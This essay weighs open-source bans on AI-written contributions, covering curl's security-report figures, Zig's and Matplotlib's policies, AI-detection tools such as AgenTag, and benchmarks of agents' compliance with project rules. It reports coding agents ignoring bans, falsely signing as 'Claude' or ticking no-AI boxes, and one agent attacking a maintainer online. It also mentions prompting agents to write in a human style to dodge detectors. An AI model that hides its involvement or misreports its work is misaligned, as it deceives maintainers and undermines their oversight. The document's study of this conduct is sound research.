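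The Linux kernel has since moved towards keeping less information about AI use with its code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported in October that the kernel was dropping its requirement for an "Assisted-by" trailer, which it had shortened only in July. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to an account from the news site LWN that LPAR quotes, but the contributor would explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git doesn't store that email with the code, so anyone checking later would have to search the mailing-list archive and match each letter to the resulting commits.

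If the project had banned AI-generated code and everyone had obeyed, the agent's function would not have entered the codebase. The maintainers could still find a copied function, because people copy code too, but a person who copied it could usually say where it came from, while someone who accepted it from an agent could not, even if they were honest.

Maintainers are worst placed when a contributor hides the use of an agent. The commit looks ordinary and has a human name on it, and the contributor may repeat the lie or may have stopped answering email. If the maintainers believe the record, they will check only that person's work and miss any AI-written code that other people hid. Otherwise, they have no way to narrow the search. The ban helps show that the project acted in good faith, but under US law an innocent infringer still infringes, though a court may reduce the damages.

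On copyright alone, a ban can do more good than harm even if some people break it. Suppose a project would receive 100 agent-written changes a year, all of them marked, and a ban would stop 90 and leave the other 10 to be submitted unmarked. If each change is equally likely to contain copied code, the ban prevents nine out of ten cases. It would do more harm than good only if a hidden case cost more than ten times as much to clean up as a marked one. If the ban stopped only half of the changes, a hidden case would need to cost just over twice as much. These numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions are doubtful. Some contributors will forget to mark their changes even where AI is allowed, and people willing to lie about using an agent may also be less careful about what it copies. The result depends mostly on how many contributors obey the ban, which a project can't easily tell from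 the absence of AI trailers.

### Ethical objections

Gentoo's council also had ethical reasons, which would still apply if the courts ruled favourably and the code were flawless. In explaining its policy, the project objects to how companies took copyrighted work to train their models, the models' use of energy and water, and the harm done to workers and the quality of services. It also mentions spam and scams.

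The objection about training data overlaps with the copyright argument but doesn't depend on it. Even if a court decides that training on open-source code is lawful, a volunteer may still resent a company for building a commercial product from their work without asking. A model trained only on material whose creators agreed to it would resolve this objection, and a small model running on the contributor's own computer might resolve most of the objection about energy use, but neither would do much for people who have lost work to AI.

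A ban does very little to reduce these harms. Gentoo's contributors account for a tiny share of the world's AI use, and the ban doesn't stop Gentoo from distributing programs that other people wrote with AI. The ban makes more sense as a refusal to take part. People can reasonably decline to build their own project with something they think is wrong, even if declining changes nothing elsewhere.

People who hold this view object only to where the code came from. A project worried about copying might accept an agent's three-line fix, as QEMU now does, because there is so little in it to copy. That reason for exempting small changes doesn't apply to a project with an ethical objection. Undisclosed use of an agent also wrongs such a project even if the fix works and nobody finds out, much as a vegetarian is wronged by being served soup that, unknown to them, contains meat stock.

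## The quality and review-load arguments for a ban

An agent can write the three-line settings-file fix in a couple of minutes. The maintainer might then need half an hour to work out why the program crashed, decide whether an empty file should count as an error, and check that the new lines don't break anything else. Someone with no worries about copyright or ethics may still want a ban because of this imbalance.

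Supporters of bans argue that AI-written code is worse on average, that reviewing it takes too much work even when some of it is good, or that maintainers review strangers' code partly to train future colleagues, which an agent never becomes. These arguments justify different rules, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Why review has become the bottleneck

A contributor once had to understand the code, write the change, test it and explain it before anyone else spent time on it. That work limited how much one person could send and put off people who weren't serious. AI now does most of that work, but the reviewer's job is much the same. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) quotes GitHub's summary from February: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

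Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules in cloud systems, once received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. One maintainer found the number alone discouraging. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), someone still had to read and understand each request, judge whether it was correct and secure, think about its upkeep, usually ask questions, and often find a second reviewer. At half an hour each, the 20 reviews would take ten hours.

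A single pull request can also overload reviewers. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, submitted 19,000 lines of code generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers then petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites this as a stark case of the imbalance. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading the code once would take more than 47 hours.

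*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large commercial program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers spend 30 minutes on each finding would cost $128,000, before any fixes. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, and its example assumes that nobody groups or filters the findings first. But even if filtering removed nine-tenths of them, checking the rest would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

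### False reports at curl, then true ones

The fullest record of the load on one project comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and library that runs in phones, cars, games consoles and most other connected devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on the security reports it receives. These reports describe flaws rather than contribute code, but the figures show what happens to a small team when AI makes submissions easy to produce.

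From April 2019, the curl project paid rewards of $500 to $10,000 to people who found vulnerabilities. About one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference that by the start of 2026 it was one in 20 or 30. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of a web protocol. The report named a function that did not exist and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg admitted to spending far too long on it.

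The project asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It tried banning them, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January it stopped paying for reports.

The false reports had almost disappeared by the spring, although nearly every report now involved AI. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them were again turning out to be real vulnerabilities. With twice the reports and three times the success rate, there were roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

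It isn't clear why the reports improved. Without a reward, people had less reason to invent flaws, but Stenberg saw little effect in the first days after the payments stopped. AI tools also got better in those months, and curl's figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The better reports made more work for the maintainers. According to Stenberg's October slides, each report takes hours to days, and good ones take longer because someone has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, find out when it entered the code and write an advisory for users. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *Tag Archives* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and worried about the health of the team. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October the project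 would handle all but the most serious reports in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work.

The team then asked for more. In late October it joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which soon sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
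| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the last report's advice would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. Most were problems that no user had run into.

People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore vulnerability reports made with it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that a vulnerability endangers users no matter who found it, so the project can't ignore it. A project that refuses an AI-written patch loses only the patch, and a maintainer can still write another, but refusing an accurate report leaves users exposed to a flaw that an attacker with the same tools can find.

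The curl figures therefore support the load argument much better than the quality argument. They also show how quickly a rule based on average quality can go out of date. By April, a project that had banned AI-made security reports at the end of 2025, when fewer than one in twenty were valid, would have been rejecting nearly all the real vulnerabilities reported to it.

### Is AI-written code worse?

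*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) describes pull requests to Zig that were full of invented functions and would not compile, and first-time contributors who sent 10,000 lines. Other pull requests looked fine until a maintainer asked a question and the contributor pasted back a chatbot's mistaken answer, sometimes after denying any use of AI. Cro, the Zig Software Foundation's vice-president of community, calls this misuse of the tool, but says it accounts for the overwhelming majority of the AI-based contributions Zig received. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that Matplotlib, the most widely used Python library for drawing charts, also had a surge of low-quality contributions from people using coding agents.

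These accounts come from people who read the code, but they probably overstate the problem because maintainers notice AI when it goes wrong. A contributor who uses an agent well, tests the result and answers questions from their own knowledge looks like any other contributor, so maintainers don't realize that some of the good work they see is AI-assisted.

Assessments of AI contributions also go out of date. At FOSDEM, Stenberg said that the patches AI tools proposed were never good. In November, some patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a person still had to work out the fix. In January, Stenberg did not regard pull requests to curl as a problem, because nobody spends time on one until it passes about 200 automatic checks. By late October, though, AI-assisted requests had risen steeply, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24,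 2026* found that their quality was "not always top notch". Contributors were pasting in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected that some did not understand what their agent had made.

Merge rates, the share of requests that maintainers accept, depend on more than quality, though they seem a fairer measure of it than anyone's impression. When researchers introduced the AIDev collection in 2025, they found that maintainers accepted agents' requests less often than people's, even though the agents' changes were structurally simpler. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Their merge rate also falls when a project with a ban rejects flawless agent-written code, and rises when a team merges its own agent's work without reading it. The second effect could be large, since Amplifying found that an independent human had reviewed only 44% of agents' merged requests.

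Even an excellent change may not belong in a project. The developers of Bun, a JavaScript runtime owned by Anthropic, keep their own modified copy of Zig. They made one part of their build process four times faster, but said they weren't offering the work back because of Zig's ban. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that a Zig developer replied that the project would have refused the patch anyway, because it changed how the compiler analyses code in a way that affected the design of the language. If the patch had been submitted and refused, a merge-rate study would have counted the refusal against the agents, although neither the ban nor the effect on the language's design was a defect in the patch.

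Defects are harder to count because a bug can take months to surface. Stenberg mentions data suggesting that AI-written code may contain more mistakes than human-written code, but points out that programmers invented tests and code review because people make mistakes too. Tests and review work regardless of how the code was produced.

Critics of bans argue more generally that provenance is only a proxy for quality, so projects should judge the code. Yang and colleagues studied the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and identified a "quality-first" group of projects that do this, applying their existing standards to everyone and writing no special rules for AI.

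The usual reply is that judging the code is the part that takes the most work. Insurers charge young drivers more because they can't ride along with each one, and maintainers could likewise use provenance to avoid reading hundreds of changes. But an insurer can check a driver's age, while maintainers mostly depend on contributors to disclose AI use. Where a project has automatic tests, they are a better quick filter because they work on dishonest contributors too. They would have stopped the pull requests to Zig that didn't compile. But tests can't show whether a change takes a sensible approach, and Cro does not want code from people who submit whatever passes.

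The evidence that AI-written changes are worse on average is real but patchy, and much of it describes careless people using older tools. It gives maintainers a reason to review AI-written changes more carefully, but it is a poor reason to refuse a change they have already read and found to be good.

### What a ban saves in a week

The review-load argument would hold even if agents wrote better code than people. Forty good changes still take a long time to read, and someone has to maintain them afterwards. A Home Assistant maintainer quoted by Chiang complains about how many changes AI lets people send, each of which a maintainer must verify.

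Willison also asks why a maintainer should review a stranger's change that was mostly written by a language model, instead of asking their own model to write one. The maintainer knows the project better, can write a better prompt, and doesn't have to wait for a stranger to answer questions. According to Cro, even before AI, writing a change often took less effort than guiding someone else's to completion. The stranger's pull request is still useful if they found the bug, tested the fix on unusual hardware, or spent a day ruling out worse solutions, but a good bug report could convey most of that without the code.

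Suppose a project receives 40 pull requests a week, 28 of them AI-generated, and each takes 30 minutes to review. A ban that stops half of the AI-generated requests would save seven of the 20 hours reviewers spend each week, which is a lot for volunteers with other jobs.

The saving shrinks if more people ignore the ban, and shrinks further if maintainers try to find out who did. In the same example, 26 requests still arrive, including 14 undisclosed violations. If a maintainer spends ten minutes checking each one for signs of AI, the checks take four hours and 20 minutes, and the ban saves less than three hours.

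| AI-made requests that the ban stops | Review time saved | Time spent on ten-minute checks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 28 | 14 h | 2 h | 12 h saved |
| 14 of 28 | 7 h | 4 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min saved |
| 7 of 28 | 3 h 30 min | 5 h 30 min | 2 h lost |
| None | 0 h | 6 h 40 min | 6 h 40 min lost |

If the ban stops half of the AI-made requests, checks of just over 16 minutes each wipe out the saving.

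The table assumes the checks never find anything. Each hidden AI-made change that a maintainer catches before the full review saves 30 minutes, so catching seven of the 14 would raise the net saving in the second row to six hours and ten minutes. Wrong guesses reduce the saving, because an honest contributor who is accused will probably argue and may leave.

Maintainers can also stop checking whether contributions are AI-generated and review whatever arrives on its merits. They then keep the full seven hours, and the ban still turns away people who are willing to obey it. This is probably the most efficient way to run a ban, but it is a little unfair to honest contributors, who hold back good AI-written fixes while dishonest ones get theirs reviewed.

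The ban may also save less than seven hours. People who read a project's rules and follow them are likely to be its more careful contributors. If their requests needed only 15 minutes each, the ban saves three and a half hours. People who ignore the rules may still submit the worst requests, though a maintainer needs only seconds to close one that doesn't compile, so most of the bad requests may take less time than their number would imply. The project also loses any good work that the ban deters. If four of the 14 deterred requests were worth merging, it loses four fixes.

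A limit on volume would reduce the review load more directly than a ban. In October, curl began limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. That would stop one person from sending 20 requests in 15 minutes, but not 20 strangers from sending one each. A ban could still help with the strangers if they read it.

### Review as an investment in people

Cro's main argument for Zig's ban would still apply if every AI-written change were correct and quick to review. Like many successful projects, Zig receives more pull requests than its core team can handle. Its maintainers still help newcomers improve imperfect requests, although accepting only polished ones would be more efficient. They expect most of the benefit to come later, when some of those newcomers have become trusted, productive contributors. Cro describes a first request as a small bet on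 the person who sent it and calls this approach "contributor poker", after the saying that a good poker player plays the person and not the cards.

Some of these bets on newcomers have worked out well. Cro credits Ryan Liptak with, among other things, letting Zig's users set a program's icon on Windows, and considers Frank Denis's work on its cryptography code invaluable. But the core team has limited time, and good pull requests have already gone unreviewed for long periods, which may have driven away people worth keeping. Spending time on someone who passes questions to a chatbot leaves less for other newcomers. Cro accepts that a person who uses a language model could be a valid contributor, but considers it irrational to take the extra risk when so many other people are waiting.

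On this view, it matters less that maintainers can't always tell who used AI. Cro thinks critics who raise this miss the point, because the team wants contributors who understand the code and will still answer for it after the merge, not proof that every line is handmade. It learns who those people are over months of conversation. Willison reads the argument more strongly than Cro states it, and concludes that time spent on even a perfect AI-assisted pull request doesn't give Zig new people it can trust.

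Matplotlib applies similar reasoning to a small part of its work. Its maintainers label some problems "good first issue". These are well documented, not urgent and need no deep knowledge of the library. In Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the maintainers explain that they keep these problems for newcomers who might stay, and that they will close AI-generated pull requests for them. An experienced developer could often fix such a problem faster than they could write the description, but the maintainers leave it open so that a beginner can learn how to set up the code, write a test and respond to a review. An agent can make the same fix in minutes, which takes away that chance to learn. The agent that later attacked Shambaugh online had submitted a speed improvement for one of these problems.

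For the rest of its work, Matplotlib allows people to use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't have solved themselves. It bars agents from opening requests or posting comments, and asks contributors to disclose any AI use. This policy fits the investment argument more closely than a total ban, because it protects the tasks that train people while still letting them use the tools.

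The objection that provenance is only a proxy is weaker for issues reserved for beginners. Who did the work matters directly there, because a correct fix can't make up for a beginner's lost chance to learn. On other issues, provenance is an imperfect proxy for whether the contributor understands the change and is likely to stay. Many people who write every line themselves send one fix and never come back.

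Some people who rely on AI do come back. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 vulnerabilities that the project later published, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, describes the cooperation as entirely positive and says Aisle's staff have written several dozen changes to curl themselves. If curl had turned away everyone who used AI, it would have lost one of its most valuable relationships. Aisle's engineers are paid specialists, however, and a project shouldn't expect the same from a stranger who has just installed an agent.

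Reviewing the work of an agent acting alone is less likely to benefit a project in the long run than reviewing a beginner's. The agent usually starts each task without any memory of the last review, so a maintainer's explanation is lost unless somebody writes it down. Projects can put these explanations in instruction files that agents read, and Kyverno's maintainers are exploring this to get better contributions. A good instruction file might improve hundreds of later requests, which is more than most beginners ever give back. But the agent won't take over a neglected part of the program or return next year to fix what it broke.

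Investing in people also carries risk. In 2024 a programmer discovered that xz, a widely used compression tool, contained a hidden way into computers. A contributor had planted it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Chiang cites this case to argue that turning strangers away does little for security, because serious attacks tend to come through accounts a project already trusts.

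The need to train newcomers is the strongest reason to refuse AI-generated work from first-time contributors, and it weakens as people gain experience, but Zig's ban applies to everyone. Someone who has maintained part of the compiler for five years has already justified the time the team spent training them. If they check an agent's three-line fix and promise to maintain it, this argument gives no reason to refuse it.

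## Whether a ban can be enforced

The three lines for the settings file look the same whether a person or an agent wrote them, so a ban can work only if maintainers recognise AI-made requests by some other sign and refuse them, or if contributors and their agents obey the rule without anyone checking. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026.

### Agents that leave their names

The easiest violations to catch are those that nobody tried to hide, such as pull requests that come from a bot account, carry an agent's commit trailer or link to the agent's work session. Ghaleb searched the agents' pull requests in the AIDev collection and found the agent's name in 98% of those by Copilot and Devin, 83% of those by Codex and all of those by Claude Code. A project could automatically search each new pull request for such names and would rarely flag a human's work by mistake, although the search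 would have to distinguish the coding agent Cursor from the database term "cursor".

These percentages overstate how well the method works, because AIDev used some of the same marks to find the pull requests. For example, it did not label a pull request as Claude Code's if the Claude Code trailer was missing. A search for names therefore catches only people who don't know about the ban or don't mind breaking it openly. To catch anyone else, maintainers have to judge from the writing and the code.

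### What gives an agent away

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tested whether agents have recognisable habits. It measured 41 features of 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, including the length of the commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description and the density of conditional statements in the code. A classifier was trained on these features by building a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It identified which agent had written pull requests that were not in its training data with an F1 score of 97.2%.

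F1 combines precision, the share of requests attributed to an agent that came from it, and recall, the share of that agent's requests that the program found. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so both must be high for a program to score well. For Claude Code, precision was 82% and recall was 57%, which gives an F1 of 67%. The program was usually right when it named Claude Code, but it missed 43% of Claude Code's requests.

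Ghaleb proposed that maintainers use this program to flag pull requests that were probably made by AI. But the study included no human requests, so it showed only that the program can tell agents from one another. The program would have had to attribute a request written by a person to one of the five agents.

AgenTag, which Ghaleb released in August, fills this gap with 6,618 requests that AIDev labels as human. It first deletes the marks agents use to identify themselves, including trailers, links to the tools' websites, standard templates and the agents' names. It then uses the title and description, the commit messages, the added code, and the 41 measurements. Language models convert the text and code into long lists of numbers, which are similar for similar passages. A small neural network learns to turn these into positions on a kind of map, where requests by the same author lie close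 together and far from those by other authors. To classify a new request, AgenTag finds its position and picks the group whose average position is nearest.

Nearly all the information that distinguishes agents is in what they write about the code. On a sample with roughly equal numbers from most agents, AgenTag scored 0.89 from descriptions and commit messages alone, 0.91 with the measurements added, and 0.59 from the code alone. Adding the code to everything else did not help. Codex writes short titles, descriptions and commit messages. Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code tends to write a summary line followed by detailed bullet points.

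The August work also corrected the January study, which had described Codex as the agent that writes detailed, multi-line commit messages. Codex writes the briefest ones, and the earlier program had evidently recognised Codex by the absence of multi-line messages. Some of the other agents' messages had several lines only because of their trailers. Once Ghaleb removed these, the share of multi-line commits fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

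A detector that depends on descriptions is poorly suited to enforcing a ban on AI-written code. It would probably miss someone who has an agent write the settings-file fix but writes the description themselves, and it could wrongly flag someone who writes the fix by hand but asks a model to improve the English in the description.

### How well AgenTag tells AI from human work

On the separate task of telling agents' requests from people's, AgenTag scores 0.89 with all four kinds of evidence. It scores 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code. Ghaleb tested it on equal numbers of AI and human requests, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and the result for code alone is only modestly better than that.

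The 0.89 is partly due to how AIDev was compiled. Its human requests come from more popular projects than its agent requests, so a program could score well by recognising popular projects. When Ghaleb matched the two groups by popularity, the score fell to 0.86. In a stricter test, Ghaleb used only the title and description, included only the 810 projects that had both kinds of request, and tested AgenTag on projects it had not trained on. It scored 0.81, which is probably the best guide to how the detector would perform for a project that installed it.

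Even that may be optimistic now, because the newest requests in the data date from July 2025 and agents' habits change. When Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the agents' requests and tested it on the rest, its average score for naming the agent fell from 0.81 to 0.75 within about seven months. New agents keep appearing too. AgenTag can often detect that a request came from an agent it wasn't trained on, but Ghaleb's test of this included no human requests, so it is unclear how often AgenTag would mistake a new agent's request for a person's.

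Operators can deliberately make detection harder. Ghaleb points out that telling the agent, in a file it reads, to write in a plain, human style takes less effort than modifying the agent itself. Nobody has measured how much such an instruction would lower AgenTag's score.

### When most of the flagged requests are human

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-made requests and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. On equal numbers of each, it would score 0.90, slightly better than AgenTag at its best. The number of human requests it wrongly flags depends on how many of the requests are AI-made, as the table shows for 1,000 requests.

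| Share that is AI-made | AI-made requests flagged | Human requests flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 21% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but as the AI-made share falls, there are fewer AI-made requests to find and more human ones to misjudge. A flag therefore becomes less reliable as more people obey the ban. If a project cut its AI-made requests from 30% to 5%, it would go from one wrong flag for every four correct ones to two wrong flags for every correct one. For only one flag in 20 to be wrong at the 5% level, the detector would have to misjudge only about one human request in 400 while still catching 90% of the AI-made ones.

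The assumed false-alarm rate of 10% is realistic. When Ghaleb ran AgenTag on the 6,618 requests labelled human, it rated 693 of them, or 10.5%, as more likely AI than not. Some of those labels were wrong, because about 19% of the 693 had contained an explicit mark of AI use. Ghaleb had deleted these marks before running AgenTag, so it could not have used them. The true false-alarm rate is therefore lower than 10.5%, but it is unknown because more of the 693 may have been AI-made without any mark.

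A project could act only on the detector's most confident ratings, though it would then miss more AI-made requests. Of the requests labelled human, 87 were rated above 0.9, and 39% of these carried a mark of AI use. That proportion is much higher, but for the other 53, a maintainer would have had no evidence to show the contributor except the detector's rating. A high rating is a fair reason to read a request more carefully or ask its author a question, but a weak reason to refuse it.

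### Accusations that nobody can settle

Most maintainers have no detector and rely on intuition. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) examines how developers discuss AI-made work online. One developer took five minutes to conclude that AI had written nearly all of a request of one or two thousand lines. Another complained about a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

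In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose title or label called them AI "slop", a term for low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories by the end of July 2026. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the request looked AI-made, and bots gave the same reason in 54 more. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 requests.

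About 4% of the authors, roughly 73 people, protested. Some questioned the decision or asked the maintainers to reopen the request, some were abusive, and some denied using AI. Raskin and colleagues do not report whether any of the denials were true. Some were probably lies, like those told to Zig's maintainers. But if a detector or maintainer wrongly flags even a few per cent of human work, some contributors will face false accusations, and some of those 73 may be among them.

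The low rate of protest is only weak evidence that maintainers usually judge correctly. Half of the rejected requests closed within about six hours, and a newcomer whose first fix is labelled "slop" may leave without protesting. Raskin and colleagues also warn that maintainers may have applied the label to poor work by inexperienced people. Proven cases of false accusation are hard to find because neither side can prove whether the contributor used AI, unless the contributor recorded their screen.

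Some projects let people appeal when their requests are closed. The bot for Refined GitHub, a browser add-on, closes requests that look AI-made but may invite a human author to add a screenshot or video of the change working. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, welcomes a new submission from anyone whose request it closed in error. Such appeals take an honest contributor a few minutes, though a capable agent might meet the same demands.

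The harm from a mistake depends on what the project does next. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions in project policies, of which 48% were closing requests and 21% were banning or blocking users. A contributor loses an afternoon's work if a maintainer wrongly closes their request, and the chance to contribute again if the maintainer wrongly blocks them. A few projects also denounce offenders in public, which is harder to undo than closing a request or blocking a user.

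### Asking agents to refuse

A ban would need much less detection if agents obeyed it. An agent that finds a ban in the project's files could decline the work, or at least warn the person who asked for it. Projects can put such a rule in several places, including CONTRIBUTING.md, the usual guide for human contributors, and AGENTS.md, which many coding agents load automatically when they start work. The llama.cpp project uses both. Its AGENTS.md contains the rules on refusing work and handing it back to a person, but an agent has to look elsewhere for the rules on disclosure and testing.

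In July, Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find and obey these rules. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 real bug reports from 49 repositories, each paired with one rule that was already in force before the project fixed the bug. There are four types of rule:

- Refuse: the project does not accept AI-made contributions, so the agent should decline.
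- Disclose: the contribution must state truthfully which AI produced it.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- Hand off: a particular step, such as opening the request, belongs to a human.

In each run, an agent received the bug report and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix, with all later history removed so that it could not look up the answer. The agent had to fix the bug, commit the change and write a description for the pull request. A program checked directly observable facts, such as whether the agent had run a test. A language model judged the rest and had to cite evidence from the record for every answer. A refusal counted only if the agent stated that it was declining because the project didn't accept AI contributions. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 of its runs under bans without a contribution, but these did not count as refusals because in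 every case it had failed to solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues tested each rule under four conditions. In the unaided condition, they changed nothing in the project. In the reminder condition, they added one sentence to AGENTS.md telling the agent to comply with the project's AI policy. In the quotation condition, they copied the rule itself into that file. In the feedback condition, they waited until an unaided agent had broken the rule, then sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in an agent program called OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among these four combinations of model and agent program.

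| Rule | Unaided | After a reminder | With the rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand off | 0% | Too few cases | Too few cases | 0–33% |

Unaided agents usually didn't see the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding runs where the rule was already in a file that the agent loads automatically. Of the 248 violations in those 347 runs, 242 happened without the agent opening the file. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks 92% of the time because it tests its work whether or not a project requires it.

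Knowing about a ban made little difference. With the rule quoted in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs and the other agents never did. After a message that named the ban and asked them to withdraw, Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of 30 cases, DeepSeek in four, GPT-5.3-Codex in two and GPT-5.5 in none. (Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused under any condition, but their own table includes these exceptions.)

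Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily follow instructions that add a step to their work but resist those that would undo it, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing tasks and never for stopping. The disclosure rates fit this pattern, rising to 76–77% for the two best agents when the researchers quoted the rule. Nobody has tested the guess about training, however. The agents were probably also influenced by the user's request for the fix, since they had to choose between that request and a stranger's rule.

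Some of the agents' disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as "Claude", a competitor's model. In other runs, an agent ticked a box on the project's form declaring that no AI had taken part. A project that asks every contributor to tick such a box may therefore receive false declarations that no person intended or read. Yang and colleagues recommend that the software around the model insert the tool's true name automatically, which would prevent the false signatures.

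### How much the benchmark settles

Most cells in the full results come from only 25 to 30 runs, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%. For handing off a step, there were only nine or ten usable runs per agent. The difference between GPT-5.5's three refusals and the other agents' zero may be due to chance.

The submissions were also simulated. The agents wrote commits and a description on a sealed-off copy of the project, and the researchers counted that as contributing. This is somewhat harsh, because an agent that prepares a fix for its user's own copy of a program hasn't broken a rule about contributions, and in practice a person might read the description, notice the ban and decide not to send it. But when an agent opens pull requests by itself, no one reviews them before they are sent, so the ban works only if the agent chooses to follow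 it.

Every run began with a user asking for a particular fix, and agents rarely refused such a request. The researchers did not test what an agent would do if its operator told it to find some project to help and it could choose one without a ban. They also used only simple bugs and one wording of each rule. Developers have since released newer models, and they could train models to refuse banned work.

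A newer benchmark shows little sign of improvement so far. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, October 2026) turned the documentation of 12 projects, including Matplotlib, into 823 rules that a program can check, 37 of them about AI contributions. The researchers gave four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) 500 bugs to fix. They ran each model in two agent programs and told the agents where to find the rules and to read them first. The agents tried to fetch the rules in only 29% of runs and obtained any of the text in 13%.

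The AI rules had the lowest compliance of the eight categories, at 15% in one agent program and 21% in the other. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it, the agents opened it in 92% of runs, but compliance with the AI rules rose only to 27% and 31%. The same file raised compliance with rules about commits to 87% and 90%. The agents could evidently follow the file's instructions for formatting commits, but they often left out the disclosures it also required. Dang and colleagues do not report separately how often agents refused work that a ban prohibited.

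These disclosure rates look much lower than the 77% that Yang and colleagues recorded for Sonnet 4.6 with the rule quoted, but the models and scoring methods differ. The length of the instructions may also matter. Yang and colleagues added a single rule to AGENTS.md, whereas the agents working on Matplotlib received a file with 167 rules. A project that wants agents to follow its AI rule should probably keep the rule short and put it in a file that agents load automatically, separate from its formatting advice.

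### Twenty-one requests with robot emojis

In March, the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to, got agents to identify themselves by offering a reward. According to Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*, requests to join the list had jumped from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. Many had a mechanical tone, and some submitters claimed to have passed checks they had failed. Checking each request to work out whether it came from a bot took too long.

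In a note added to CONTRIBUTING.md, the maintainer promised automated agents "a streamlined process for merging agent PRs" if they put three robot emojis at the end of a pull request's title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer estimated that another eight also came from bots, which would bring the total to 29, or 73%.

The estimate of eight is one person's impression, unlike the 21, which were counted. Even the 21 may include a few people, since a human who read the note might also have added the emojis in the hope of a quicker merge. If the estimate of eight is right, the note identified about seven in ten of the agents with almost no effort. That is worse than the 90% recall assumed for the detector above, but very few humans would be wrongly identified as agents, because contributors label themselves.

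The task probably explains why so many agents responded to the note here, when those in RepoComplianceBench almost never opened the policy file. An agent can fix a crash without reading a contribution guide, but to add an entry to a curated list it has to look up the entry format in the guide, where the note also appeared. The note also asked for an extra step and offered something in return. Complying with a ban means giving up the task the operator set, and an agent that labels itself under a ban gets its work rejected.

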